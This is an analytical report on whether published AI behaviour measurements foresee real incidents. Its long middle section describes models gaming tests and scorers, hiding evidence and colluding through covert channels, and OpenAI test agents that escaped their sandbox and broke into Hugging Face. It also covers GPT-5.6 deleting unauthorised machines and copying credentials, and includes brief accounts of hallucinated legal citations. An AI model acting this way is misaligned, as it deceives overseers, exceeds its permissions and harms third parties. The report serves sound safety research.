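# Do behaviour trends measured before release predict later AI incidents?

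## What would it mean for a published trend to foresee an incident?

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, test each new model for unwanted behaviour before release and publish some of the results. These behaviours include hallucination (presenting a fabricated statement as fact), sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest) and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend). Academic researchers measure the same behaviours independently. Some people who use the models come to harm, and journalists, regulators and volunteers record what happened. Whether a careful reader could have foreseen these incidents from the published measurements depends partly on the evidence and partly on what counts as foreseeing an incident.

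A behaviour trend is a change in the measured rate of one behaviour across successive models, model sizes or stages of training. If a developer finds fabrications in 5% of a model's answers, that single figure is not a trend, because the developer needs the same test's result for the previous model to tell whether the rate rose or fell. An incident is an event in which an AI system, outside a test, harms someone or something real or affects them without authorisation. A near miss is an event that could have caused such harm but did not.

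### Where the trends come from

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests and their results. A typical result is the share of responses that show a given behaviour when the developer runs the model on a set of prompts or tasks, and the card often includes the previous model's figure for comparison. The developer chooses the tests and may change them from one release to the next.

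Comparing companies is even harder. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), checked which of nine shared safety benchmarks the developers of seven leading models had reported. Most of the entries were empty, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two, though nearly all of these developers report the standard capability benchmarks. The report points out that the gaps don't show that companies neglect safety, since companies also run internal tests and hire people to attack their models. According to the report, the gaps do show that outsiders can seldom compare one company's safety figures with another's. Most published trends therefore compare successive models from one developer.

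Academic scaling studies give the same test to a family of models that differ in size or amount of training, then plot the results as a curve. Most abilities improve with scale, but some behaviours get worse, which is called inverse scaling. Using the same test makes the direction of change easier to trust than in a comparison between two system cards. However, the models may be research versions that few people ever use, and the researchers write the prompts themselves.

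Neither kind of document can show a trend in a behaviour nobody thought to measure. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 tested familiar risks with prompts fixed in advance, 33 searched for new examples of risks already understood, and two were designed so that wholly unforeseen behaviour could appear. The makers of only 72 benchmarks stated which risks they had left out.

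### How incidents get recorded

The most cited tally is the AI Incident Database, an open repository launched in 2020 to which anyone can submit a case. According to Stanford HAI, it holds 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 for 2024. The yearly figure had stayed under 100 until 2022. Human editors check each submission against a threshold of AI involvement, which makes the entries reliable but the process slow, and biases the collection towards English-language media and high-profile cases. Editors also keep adding incidents to past years, so a year's total may change after it is published.

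The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a broader automated monitor that gathers reports from news sources in many languages. It recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, when its six-month average was 326 a month. At that average rate, it would record about 3,900 a year, more than ten times the AI Incident Database's total for 2025. Both counts are rising steeply, but both depend on what the press chooses to cover. In a survey of business leaders by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident stayed at 8% from 2024 to 2025. Among those that reported one, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%.

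What counts as an incident also varies. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition as of July 2025, and their own definition includes near misses. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses too. An incident also need not involve a misbehaving model. Two of the three 2025 cases that Stanford HAI describes are frauds. In one, scammers impersonated the Chinese actor Jin Dong with deepfake videos, and in the other, scammers used AI tools to clone the website of a bankrupt fabric retailer. The tools did what the criminals wanted, so no hallucination or sycophancy rate could have predicted either case, and a rise in the total number of incidents partly reflects cases like these. RockCyber, a security consultancy, gives the database's own breakdown for June 2024 in its blog post *AI Incident and Benchmark Trends*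 (2026): of 37 new entries, nine concerned disinformation and deepfakes, five concerned fraud and scams, and eight came under safety and reliability.

Most of the databases rely on voluntary effort. Wei and Heim note that they lack industry and government backing, and that their entries often omit the details an engineer would need to learn from the failure. By November 2025, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI, and the EU's had yet to take effect. As such duties take effect, the number of recorded incidents will probably rise even if the models don't change.

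### Leading and lagging indicators

Safety engineers have tried for decades to find warnings in routine measurements. They distinguish lagging indicators, which count outcomes such as injuries, leaks and failed alarms after they happen, from leading indicators, which change before the outcome they are meant to warn of. In refining, one leading indicator is the percentage of equipment overdue for inspection. A rising percentage suggests that something will eventually break, but a plant with no overdue inspections can still have a failure.

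The standard cautionary case is the explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas. On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid escaped through a vent stack, and the vapour cloud exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. BP then set up a panel under James Baker, the former US Secretary of State. The panel's report (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) distinguished personal safety, which covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which covers leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and the other conditions that lead to fires and explosions. BP had judged process safety mainly by injury rates, which measure personal safety. Those rates were improving, but the panel found that they gave the company "a false sense of confidence" and did not predict process safety at any of its five US refineries.

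*Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), shows that the refinery's process safety measures worsened while its managers were praising its injury rate. In July 2004 they told a visiting executive that the recordable injury rate was the "best ever". Between 2002 and 2004, annual releases of material from pipes and vessels rose from 399 to 607, and the share of process safety tasks closed on time fell from 95% to 79%, against a target of 90%. The manager responsible noted that the share had dropped after the company removed it from the bonus formula. Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance in 2005 "may be the best ever".

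So there was a trend that pointed the right way. BP tracked the escapes but did not use the figures to manage the site, and senior executives usually saw them averaged with those of other sites. Other warnings were never recorded as figures. In more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the instrument that measured it, and operators had not reported it. The investigators were looking back from a disaster, and nobody has held the same inquiry into refineries with similar figures and no explosion.

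The same number can also be either a leading or a lagging indicator. For example, an escape of material is a lagging indicator of how well a plant contains its contents and may be a leading indicator of an explosion. The panel thought that past explosions don't help much to predict future ones, because they are rare and seldom share a cause, and it recommended that companies track both kinds of indicator together. The CSB concluded that the refining industry had no standardised and demonstrably effective process safety indicators available, and asked the industry's trade association and the refinery workers' union to lead the writing of a standard.

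In these terms, AI incident counts are lagging indicators. The rates in system cards may be leading indicators, but they would have to be shown to change before the harm does. A falling hallucination rate might be like a shrinking inspection backlog, or it might equally be like BP's injury rate, which was accurate but did not measure the risk of a major accident.

### From a failure rate to a count of incidents

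A measured failure rate is one of four quantities that together produce an incident count:

*recorded incidents = exposure × failure rate × chance that a failure does harm × chance that someone records the harm*

Exposure is how often, and in what settings, people use the model. Each later term is conditional on the one before it, so the relation holds by arithmetic as long as all four terms describe the same use of the same model. Wei and Heim describe how an incident develops in much the same way. A flaw in a system is a hazard, which becomes a situation once the system comes into contact with the outside world. A situation can end in a near miss or in harm.

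Harm can increase while a model's failure rate falls, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model gives 10 million answers in a year, 5% of them contain a fabrication, and one fabrication in 1,000 harms somebody. That makes 500,000 fabrications and 500 cases of harm. The next model halves the failure rate to 2.5%, which its system card correctly reports as progress, but use quadruples to 40 million answers a year. There are now 1,000,000 fabrications and 1,000 cases of harm, twice as many as before. In general, when use grows by a factor of *k* and nothing else changes, the number of cases falls only if the failure rate drops below 1/*k* of its old value.

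The public tally also depends on how many cases the press reports. If the press consistently reports one case in 50, the tally goes from 10 to 20. If reporters grow more alert and start catching one in 25, it goes from 10 to 40. Someone who looked only at the tally would then conclude that the models had become four times as dangerous, when each answer had become half as likely to do harm.

The same reasoning applies to the real totals. Recorded incidents rose 55% from 2024 to 2025, which is consistent with failure rates that rose, stayed level or fell. If use had doubled and the other terms had not changed, for example, the average failure rate would have fallen by about 22%. Nobody publishes the industry-wide exposure figures needed to tell which happened.

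The setting matters as much as the volume. Suppose only 1% of the first invented model's 10 million answers go into professional work where others rely on them unchecked, and the rest are harmless chat. Those 100,000 professional answers contain 5,000 fabrications, and one in ten does harm, which gives the same 500 cases. If the professional share grows to 3% while total use and the failure rate stay the same, there are 1,500 cases, but a failure rate averaged over all use would not show the increase.

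Published work rarely takes the calculation this far. Yu and colleagues warn that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm. They propose correcting for this by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. For Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, they took refusal rates from a benchmark and the frequency of requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused similar shares of test requests in two categories, 97.8% for self-harm and 95.1% for hate or toxicity. But the resulting estimates are about 1 unsafe response per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 per 100,000 for hate and toxicity, because requests involving hate or toxicity are more common and less often refused. This method covers the first two terms of the relation but leaves out whether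 a response hurts anyone and whether anyone hears of it. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks in the review distinguish between degrees of harm.

A model's failure rate may also differ between testing and real use. Test prompts cover only some of what users ask and how they ask it. A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it otherwise would.

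### What a trend can get right

"The trend foresaw the incident" can mean several things, and a trend may fit one of these meanings without fitting the others. In one hypothetical case, a hospital's AI system writes a wrong drug dose into a patient's notes.

The easiest thing for a published trend to get right is the kind of failure. If someone had published that models of this type make up figures when they summarise documents, that would tell the hospital only what to look for. Nearly any statement that models sometimes fabricate things will match some later incident, so matching the kind of failure is weak evidence of foresight unless the kind is narrow.

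A trend can also correctly show the direction of change, such as whether fabrications were becoming more or less common from one model to the next. This requires comparing like with like, which happens less often than it seems. One leaderboard measures how often models insert false information into summaries of news articles. In the latest edition of the *AI Index*, the rates for its top 15 models ran from 1.8% to 5.4%, compared with 1.3% to 2.9% for the top models a year earlier. Stanford HAI cautions that this change reflects the different models on the two lists rather than a deterioration.

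Getting the rate right is harder, because the rate measured in advance has to match the rate found in use. It is also unclear which measured rate to use. In a second test in the same report, with 6,000 questions in fields from law to mathematics, 26 models had hallucination rates between 22% and 94%. Both tests' results are called hallucination rates, but they measure different things on scales that cannot be compared. A hospital could not use either figure to predict how many wrong doses to expect.

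The last thing to foresee is the setting in which the failure does harm. A model that is accurate in a test can be unreliable in a hospital ward because the ward differs in some condition that the test held fixed. One benchmark in the *AI Index* tests whether a model can distinguish knowledge from belief. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored 98.2% on questions about true beliefs, but 64.4% when the user stated a false belief as their own. Anyone who saw only the first score would have expected the model to be a safe assistant for patients with mistaken ideas about their illness.

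A trend can match an incident on any combination of these four and miss on the rest, and in practice setting may matter most. A hospital that knows the main risk is wrong doses in discharge summaries can have a pharmacist check them without knowing whether the error rate is 2% or 4%.

### Hits, misses, false alarms and the baseline

A hit is an incident that a published trend pointed to beforehand, and a fair account of a hit states which of the four things the trend got right. A miss is an incident with no such trend before it. A false alarm is a warning with no matching incident within the period considered. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there were ten incidents and 30 published warnings, and that six of the warnings each foreshadowed a different incident. Then 60% of the incidents were foreshadowed, and 80% of the warnings were false alarms. Anyone who searches backwards from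 the incidents will calculate only the first percentage, and will find a precursor for most incidents.

A warning can be wrongly labelled a false alarm for other reasons. The follow-up period may be too short, since an incident that hasn't happened after one year may happen in the third. The warning may have worked, because the developer read the figure and fixed the fault. A rare harm may also fail to occur by chance. If a warning correctly predicts an average of one incident a year, and incidents occur independently, a year will pass without any about 37% of the time.

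Lead time is the time between a published or available warning and the incident, but its starting point is debatable. If a scaling study described a behaviour two years before an incident and the model's system card gave a rate for it three months before, the lead time is two years when the question is whether the field knew, and three months when it is whether this model's users could have known. A system card published on the day of release leaves no time between the warning and the start of use.

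Finally, a forecast has to be more accurate than a simple guess made without it. The simplest guess is that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one did, which is called the previous-rate baseline. Suppose the last model flattered its users improperly in 2.0% of conversations, the developer's tests predict 1.5% for the new one, and the true figure is 1.9%. The prediction got the direction right but was off by 0.4 percentage points, while the baseline was off by only 0.1, so the tests made the forecast worse. The baseline is hard to beat because successive models from one developer tend to resemble each other, and few studies have scored pre-release predictions against it.

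The equivalent guess for incident counts, that 2025 would repeat 2024's total of 233, would have been 129 too low. Assuming the same growth rate would have worked much better. The count grew by 56.4% from 2023 to 2024, a figure that RockCyber quotes from the previous year's *AI Index*. The same growth again gives 364 for 2025, against 362 recorded. One year's agreement may be luck, and the editors will revise the totals. But a forecaster could have made that estimate without reading any system cards, so a forecast built on behaviour trends has to improve on it or predict something that can't be estimated from the count, such as which failures will cause harm and where.

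## Did rising reward hacking foresee the break-ins by AI agents in 2026?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a language model that can run commands and use tools through connected software, over many steps, without a person directing each one. Many of these agents could not solve their test tasks in the intended way and were looking for another way to get a passing score. The break-in was therefore an extreme case of reward hacking, which developers and outside testers had been publicly reporting for almost two years.

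Reward hacking usually arises from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a program scores the model's attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever earned a high score, including shortcuts. *Reward Hacking in Claude Code RL Training* (Liu and Hu, 2026) describes large-scale reinforcement learning as standard practice for improving the leading models, so the conditions for reward hacking now exist at every large developer.

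### The record up to the spring of 2026

In September 2024 OpenAI published a system card for o1-preview and o1-mini, two models trained to reason at length before answering. Its testers had given o1-preview a capture-the-flag challenge, a hacking exercise in which the contestant must retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag. A bug stopped the target machine from starting, so nobody could have solved the exercise as designed. The model searched the test network, found a control interface that OpenAI had left reachable by mistake, and used it to start an altered copy of the target that printed the flag.

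OpenAI described the behaviour as benign and within the range of ordinary troubleshooting, and said its test systems had stayed secure. It also noted that the model, once its goal proved impossible, had gathered more resources and used them to reach the goal in an unexpected way, which OpenAI linked to the theory that capable systems will tend to seek power. The card gives no rate for this behaviour, but OpenAI observed that better reasoning contributed to more reward hacking, especially in vaguely specified tasks and in tasks that bugs had made impossible.

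At that time the behaviour could do little damage, because o1-preview was a poor hacker. With 12 attempts at each challenge, the version that OpenAI mainly tested solved 2.5% of the professional-level challenges, and the final version solved 7.3%. Most of these solutions used shortcuts that the contest organisers had not foreseen, and OpenAI counted them as successes. A legitimate shortcut can look much like cheating, so any published cheating rate depends on how the tester distinguishes the two.

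Three months later, the trend seemed to reverse. In the system card for the finished o1 model, OpenAI reported that it had not observed the reward hacking it had seen from o1-preview on cybersecurity tasks.

Anthropic reported a milder form in February 2025, in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. As a coding agent, the model sometimes wrote code that passed the tests without solving the problem. For example, if a programmer asks for a function that calculates income tax and supplies tests for three incomes, a model that special-cases the tests writes a function that works for those three incomes and no others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also sometimes edited the tests to match its code. It typically did these things after several attempts at a real solution had failed, or when the tests contradicted each other. Anthropic traced the behaviour to reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

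Trial users had not noticed the behaviour because it was rare in normal use, but automated classifiers found it in training transcripts. Anthropic reduced it before release and advised customers on how to reduce it further. That part of the card gave no rate, so readers had no published figure to compare the next model with.

Anthropic acknowledged the tendency again in May 2025, in its next card, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (quoted in a forum post by Taucher, 2025). This card did give rates for a test with impossible coding tasks, but some of them were wrong. Anthropic (2025) published the correct numbers on 5 August, in an addendum for a later model, and corrected the original card on 2 September. For more than two months, then, anyone using Anthropic's cards to plot the trend was working with faulty figures.

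In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests how much AI models can do on their own, also reported reward hacking by OpenAI's o3 model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation discussed models that cheat in tests of agents in Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. By spring 2026 the problem was well known in the field.

The figures for Anthropic's newest model were nevertheless encouraging. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model's hack rates on impossible coding problems were 37.5% and 20.0% under two test conditions, the lowest of any model compared in both. The digest also lists two cases in which the model altered a scoring system to always return perfect scores, and two in which it considered whether it was ethical to use answers it should not have had, then used them.

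Anthropic also described an episode in April 2026 involving a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to contain whatever runs inside it. Testers had told Mythos Preview to try to get out, so trying was part of its task and not reward hacking. The episode was evidence of what the model could do on request.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June 2026, METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model (METR 2026). METR normally estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

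METR could not settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the result depended on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR usually marks such runs as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Marking them as successes gave more than 270 hours, well beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. Leaving them out gave 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours). METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

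The detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software, but the post doesn't give a percentage. METR cautioned that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. It also disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post. METR did not change its conclusions because of that review.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved fairly openly, and that OpenAI had caught incidents by monitoring internal use and had shared them. METR thought this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. It added that it might worry more about a future model with much less visible misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents OpenAI shared, the model had tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

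OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July, when the agents that would attack Hugging Face were already at work. To compare the new model with the previous one, OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 each continue real coding sessions of its staff from the same point in a simulated environment. An automated monitor graded the results for misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting data in cloud storage without approval. GPT-5.6 Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored real internal use. It suspected that this was partly because the new model kept trying for longer when a task went badly. OpenAI described the absolute rates as low.

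The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, supplied another comparison for the same card. In its tests of hacking skill, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12% of runs, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI also mentioned that GPT-5.6, when given an impossible task, ran code on an external service and set off a security alert at AISI.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* gave more detail on 21 July, after the break-in. AISI had misconfigured the task, and the model had used the outside service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure. The attempt caused no damage and leaked no information, but AISI wrote that it could have succeeded against less secure systems. This was a near miss of the same kind as the July break-in, but the public learned of it too late to serve as a warning.

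### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI described what happened in a technical report in August. The tests used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a prototype it never intended to release. It switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking requests so that it could measure the models' full hacking ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access.

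The agents could, however, all reach one internal server that supplied software packages. They used it to leave messages for each other and exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet. Some then got further into Hugging Face's systems by exploiting flaws in them and using login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. They ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious internal activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and announced its role on 21 July.

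The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which METR published on 26 August. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that, of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the improvised board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

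Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task in the benchmark. They did not simply submit the flags, because they had read the benchmark's published paper and assumed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not implemented this check, so submitting the flags would have worked. The agents instead spent days trying to deceive the check, and some took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the group. The investigators concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, and that the agents joined in while recognising that it was outside the scope of their tasks. In its report, OpenAI puts more weight on a search for the solutions themselves, but in both accounts the agents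 were trying to get a score.

The investigators could establish only part of what happened. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 full transcripts, which they had to analyse largely with AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that they disclosed any removal important to their conclusions. Their remit did not include events during the models' training or checking the claims in OpenAI's own report.

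### The curves that OpenAI drew afterwards

After the incident, OpenAI searched the written reasoning its models had produced during training for earlier signs of the same behaviour. It found that cheating had risen over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one of these runs, the model also probed and exploited off-limits parts of its environment more often as training went on. Training sometimes rewarded this directly. For example, one agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original found a way to reach the original, copied it into its answer, and received a high score.

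Communication between agents followed a different pattern. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, but in rare cases agents improvised other channels when the tool was unavailable. The overall rate of this unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant during the run OpenAI examined, while the rate of more serious cases, such as passing on data that other agents should not have had, rose sharply. Tracking only the overall rate would have missed that rise.

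Although these curves look like a leading indicator, OpenAI drew them after the incident and says that hindsight made it better at recognising the relevant behaviour. It published curves only for runs that fed into the models involved, so outsiders can't tell whether the same curves also rise in training runs that lead to no incident. A forecaster would need that comparison. No outsider has confirmed the published curves either. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations that would examine, among other things, whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs.

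OpenAI's analysis of the benchmark itself may be more useful as a warning. Across many attempts, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. An unsolved task may still be solvable, but ExploitGym's creators had said that some of theirs might be impossible. Agents allowed to do more reasoning could also be more likely to join the board, and OpenAI had allowed some agents far more than its products offer.

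OpenAI had linked reward hacking to impossible tasks almost two years earlier, in the o1 system card. Listing the tasks that no earlier model had solved would have taken little work before the July runs and would have shown which tasks to watch most closely.

### How much do faulty tests explain?

The o1-preview episode, the alert at AISI and much of the activity that led to the Hugging Face attack began with a broken or unsolvable test. Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed incidents in 2026 that resembled OpenAI's. Bad test design may explain all of these incidents, which would make them poor evidence of how the models would behave elsewhere.

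Faulty tests explain why the agents had no legitimate way to succeed, and poor isolation explains how they got out. But an agent can also report that a task is impossible, and OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task.

GPT-5.6 also responded to unplanned obstacles as it had in the tests in some sessions that OpenAI described in the model's card, where its own staff were using the model for real tasks. One user had authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines. When the model couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking and deleted work on them, some of which may have been lost. In another session, a job couldn't read its files, so the model found stored login credentials and copied them to another machine without the user's authorisation.

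The faulty tasks may also have helped create the habit. OpenAI says its training runs are so large that it is hard to ensure every task can be solved as intended. When a model scores well on a broken task by an unintended route, training strengthens its tendency to use such routes, and the model carries that tendency into later tests and jobs. A misconfigured test is therefore a poor excuse for the model's behaviour, even if it explains why the behaviour appeared on a particular day.

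### Kind, direction, rate and setting

Published documents had described this kind of failure in unusual detail. The o1 card reported that a model given an impossible hacking exercise searched the surrounding network, found a service left open by mistake and used it to obtain the flag. This matches the break-ins much more closely than a general finding that models sometimes cheat. But no published document described hundreds of agents doing it together. The closest was METR's remark that one instance of GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to get another to hide evidence. One of the investigators, who had been studying this class of risk professionally, called the attack a major warning shot on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and the title of her post says it surprised her. Her surprise is fair evidence that the scale of the cooperation was not foreseeable from what had been published.

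The direction of the trend is much less clear. The table lists the comparisons with other models that testers had published by the time OpenAI announced its role.

| Published | Tester | Finding | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI | Reasoning skill in o1-preview and o1-mini contributed to more reward hacking on hacking tasks; no rate | Up |
| December 2024 | OpenAI | None observed on hacking tasks with the finished o1 | Down |
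| April 2026 | Anthropic, in the *Reward Hacking* digest | Mythos Preview hacked impossible coding tasks at rates of 37.5% and 20.0%, lowest of the models compared | Down |
| 26 June 2026 | METR | GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model on METR's agent software | Up |
| 9 July 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol took more level 3 actions than GPT-5.5 in simulated internal use | Up |
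| 9 July 2026 | AISI, in OpenAI's card | GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 15% | Down |
| 21 July 2026 | AISI | GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% | Up |

Before the attack, three comparisons showed a rise and three showed a fall. The two AISI results disagree about the same pair of models. The percentages in AISI's later study come from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, which also gives 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Mythos Preview. If the other models had about as many runs as GPT-5.4, each percentage has a margin of error of about three points either way, so the apparent fall from 15% to 12% and the apparent rise from 11.4% to 12.6% could both be due to chance. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and its rate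 of attempted cheating, and concluded that the details of training matter more. It treats its rates as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts.

"Rising reward hacking" therefore describes only part of the record. METR's result and the result of OpenAI's internal simulation both rose for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, and OpenAI attributed much of the increase to persistence. Wijk and colleagues use OpenAI's phrase "highly-persistent internal model" for the unreleased prototype that drove the attack. A reader who had given the METR and OpenAI results the most weight would have been watching for the right kind of problem. Anthropic's figures showed improvement, and AISI's tests put Mythos Preview lowest of the five models, but Anthropic also disclosed an incident in 2026.

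The damage that a single attempt could do had certainly risen. In 2024, o1-preview solved a few per cent of professional hacking challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95% of AISI's expert-level ones. These were different tests, so the results are only roughly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in seven of ten attempts, against two of ten for GPT-5.5. Each failure had therefore become more likely to do harm. AISI made this argument in a post published on the day OpenAI announced its part in the break-in, writing that the consequences of cheating could grow with capability even if the rate did not.

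No one could have used a published rate to predict how many agents would take part. The 1,200 that joined the board were at most about 6% of those launched, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, and the 700 that joined the attack were at most 3.5%. AISI's 12% is of the same order, but it measures something different, so the similarity means little. Even a better-measured rate per run would have been less useful here, because the agents changed each other's behaviour and so their runs were not independent. On 10 July one agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the board, where any other agent could get them. After that, the chance that a given agent would take part depended heavily on what the others had already done.

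The attack took place in circumstances like those described in the o1 system card, a hacking test with unsolvable tasks and an internal service within reach. But no document that OpenAI had published before the attack gave a misbehaviour rate for the prototype, because developers publish system cards with the models they release and the prototype was not for release. The GPT-5.6 card also stated that, in testing, the released models had been unable to carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets without human help. This is consistent with the attack, since the prototype did much of the work and the agents were pooling their discoveries, but it would not have prepared anyone for an attack on a real company at most four days later.

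### Was the model the problem?

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's organisation failed at least as badly as its models behaved. The company had warnings in its logs from the spring. Agents began leaving notes for each other on the package server on 12 May, and by about 26 May an internal team had seen this message board and some disallowed internet access. On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym test took control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and investigators traced the activity to the test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' activity took the server down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, fixed the flaw the agents had used, and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. The first messages on a new board appeared the next day. OpenAI's report says that the people in charge of detecting and responding to incidents had not realised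 the original message board was important.

This resembles the unreported high liquid levels at Texas City. OpenAI had watched its agents attack its servers and talk to each other two weeks earlier, so it did not need a trend in reward hacking to know about this behaviour. That near miss was a more specific warning than any rate in a system card. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

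The organisational account correctly explains why the attack was not stopped, but not why it happened. Better staff procedures would have ended the June run, but they would not have changed what the prototype did in the next test with an impossible task and a gap in its containment. The same tendency also appeared at AISI, which has different staff and systems. It seems that the model's behaviour made a break-in likely sooner or later, and that the company's failures determined when it happened and how far it went.

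OpenAI also questions whether the July runs reveal much about its products. After the incident, it built a test of how readily a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym runs. In preliminary experiments, this tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses for its products instead of its lighter research set-up. OpenAI also says that its production safeguards would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe, and that a second model, which reviews risky actions before they happen, would have caught most of the dangerous ones.

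If the result holds, it is good news for customers, and it fits METR's observation that the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat. But OpenAI wrote the test itself, after the event, and "can fall" describes what happened in some experiments. The number of incidents also depends on how much people use the model, so a lower rate may not mean fewer incidents. When OpenAI monitored its own staff's use of the model for real work, it had also found that severe actions were becoming more common, and instructions that stressed persistence could make them worse.

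The 100-fold figure also shows that most of OpenAI's published measurements covered the settings in which customers use its models. OpenAI aimed its safeguards at those settings too. The break-in came from inside the company, where the most capable model was running with fewer restrictions, on harder tasks and for longer.

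## Did reported hallucination rates foresee fabricated citations in court?

The break-in at Hugging Face began during one company's internal test of models with their safeguards switched off. Fabricated court citations come from ordinary use of public products, so developers' published hallucination rates should have a better chance of predicting them.

The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*. On 22 June 2023 Judge Castel, a federal judge in the Southern District of New York, imposed a $5,000 penalty because lawyers had cited court decisions invented by an AI tool. He attached one of them, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co.", to his opinion. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main legal research services, Westlaw and Lexis, then added the fake case to their own databases, with links to other fake cases, and took a few days to remove it.

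eDiscovery Today (2025) points to a similar ruling eight days before *Mata*, in *Scott v. Federal National Mortgage Association*. A plaintiff without a lawyer had filed several fake citations and quotations, and the court surmised that AI had generated them.

Courts knew by the middle of 2023 that chatbots invent legal citations. Hallucination rates published in 2025 therefore came too late to predict the problem itself, but they could still have predicted whether it would grow.

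### OpenAI's two tests

OpenAI (2025) reported a sharp rise in hallucination when it published the system card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025. It compared them with o1, an earlier reasoning model, on two tests it uses to elicit hallucinations. SimpleQA has about 4,000 factual questions with short answers, and PersonQA covers publicly available facts about people. For each test, OpenAI gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly and the percentage on which it hallucinated. These don't always add up to 100%, presumably because the models declined to answer some questions, but OpenAI doesn't explain the gap.

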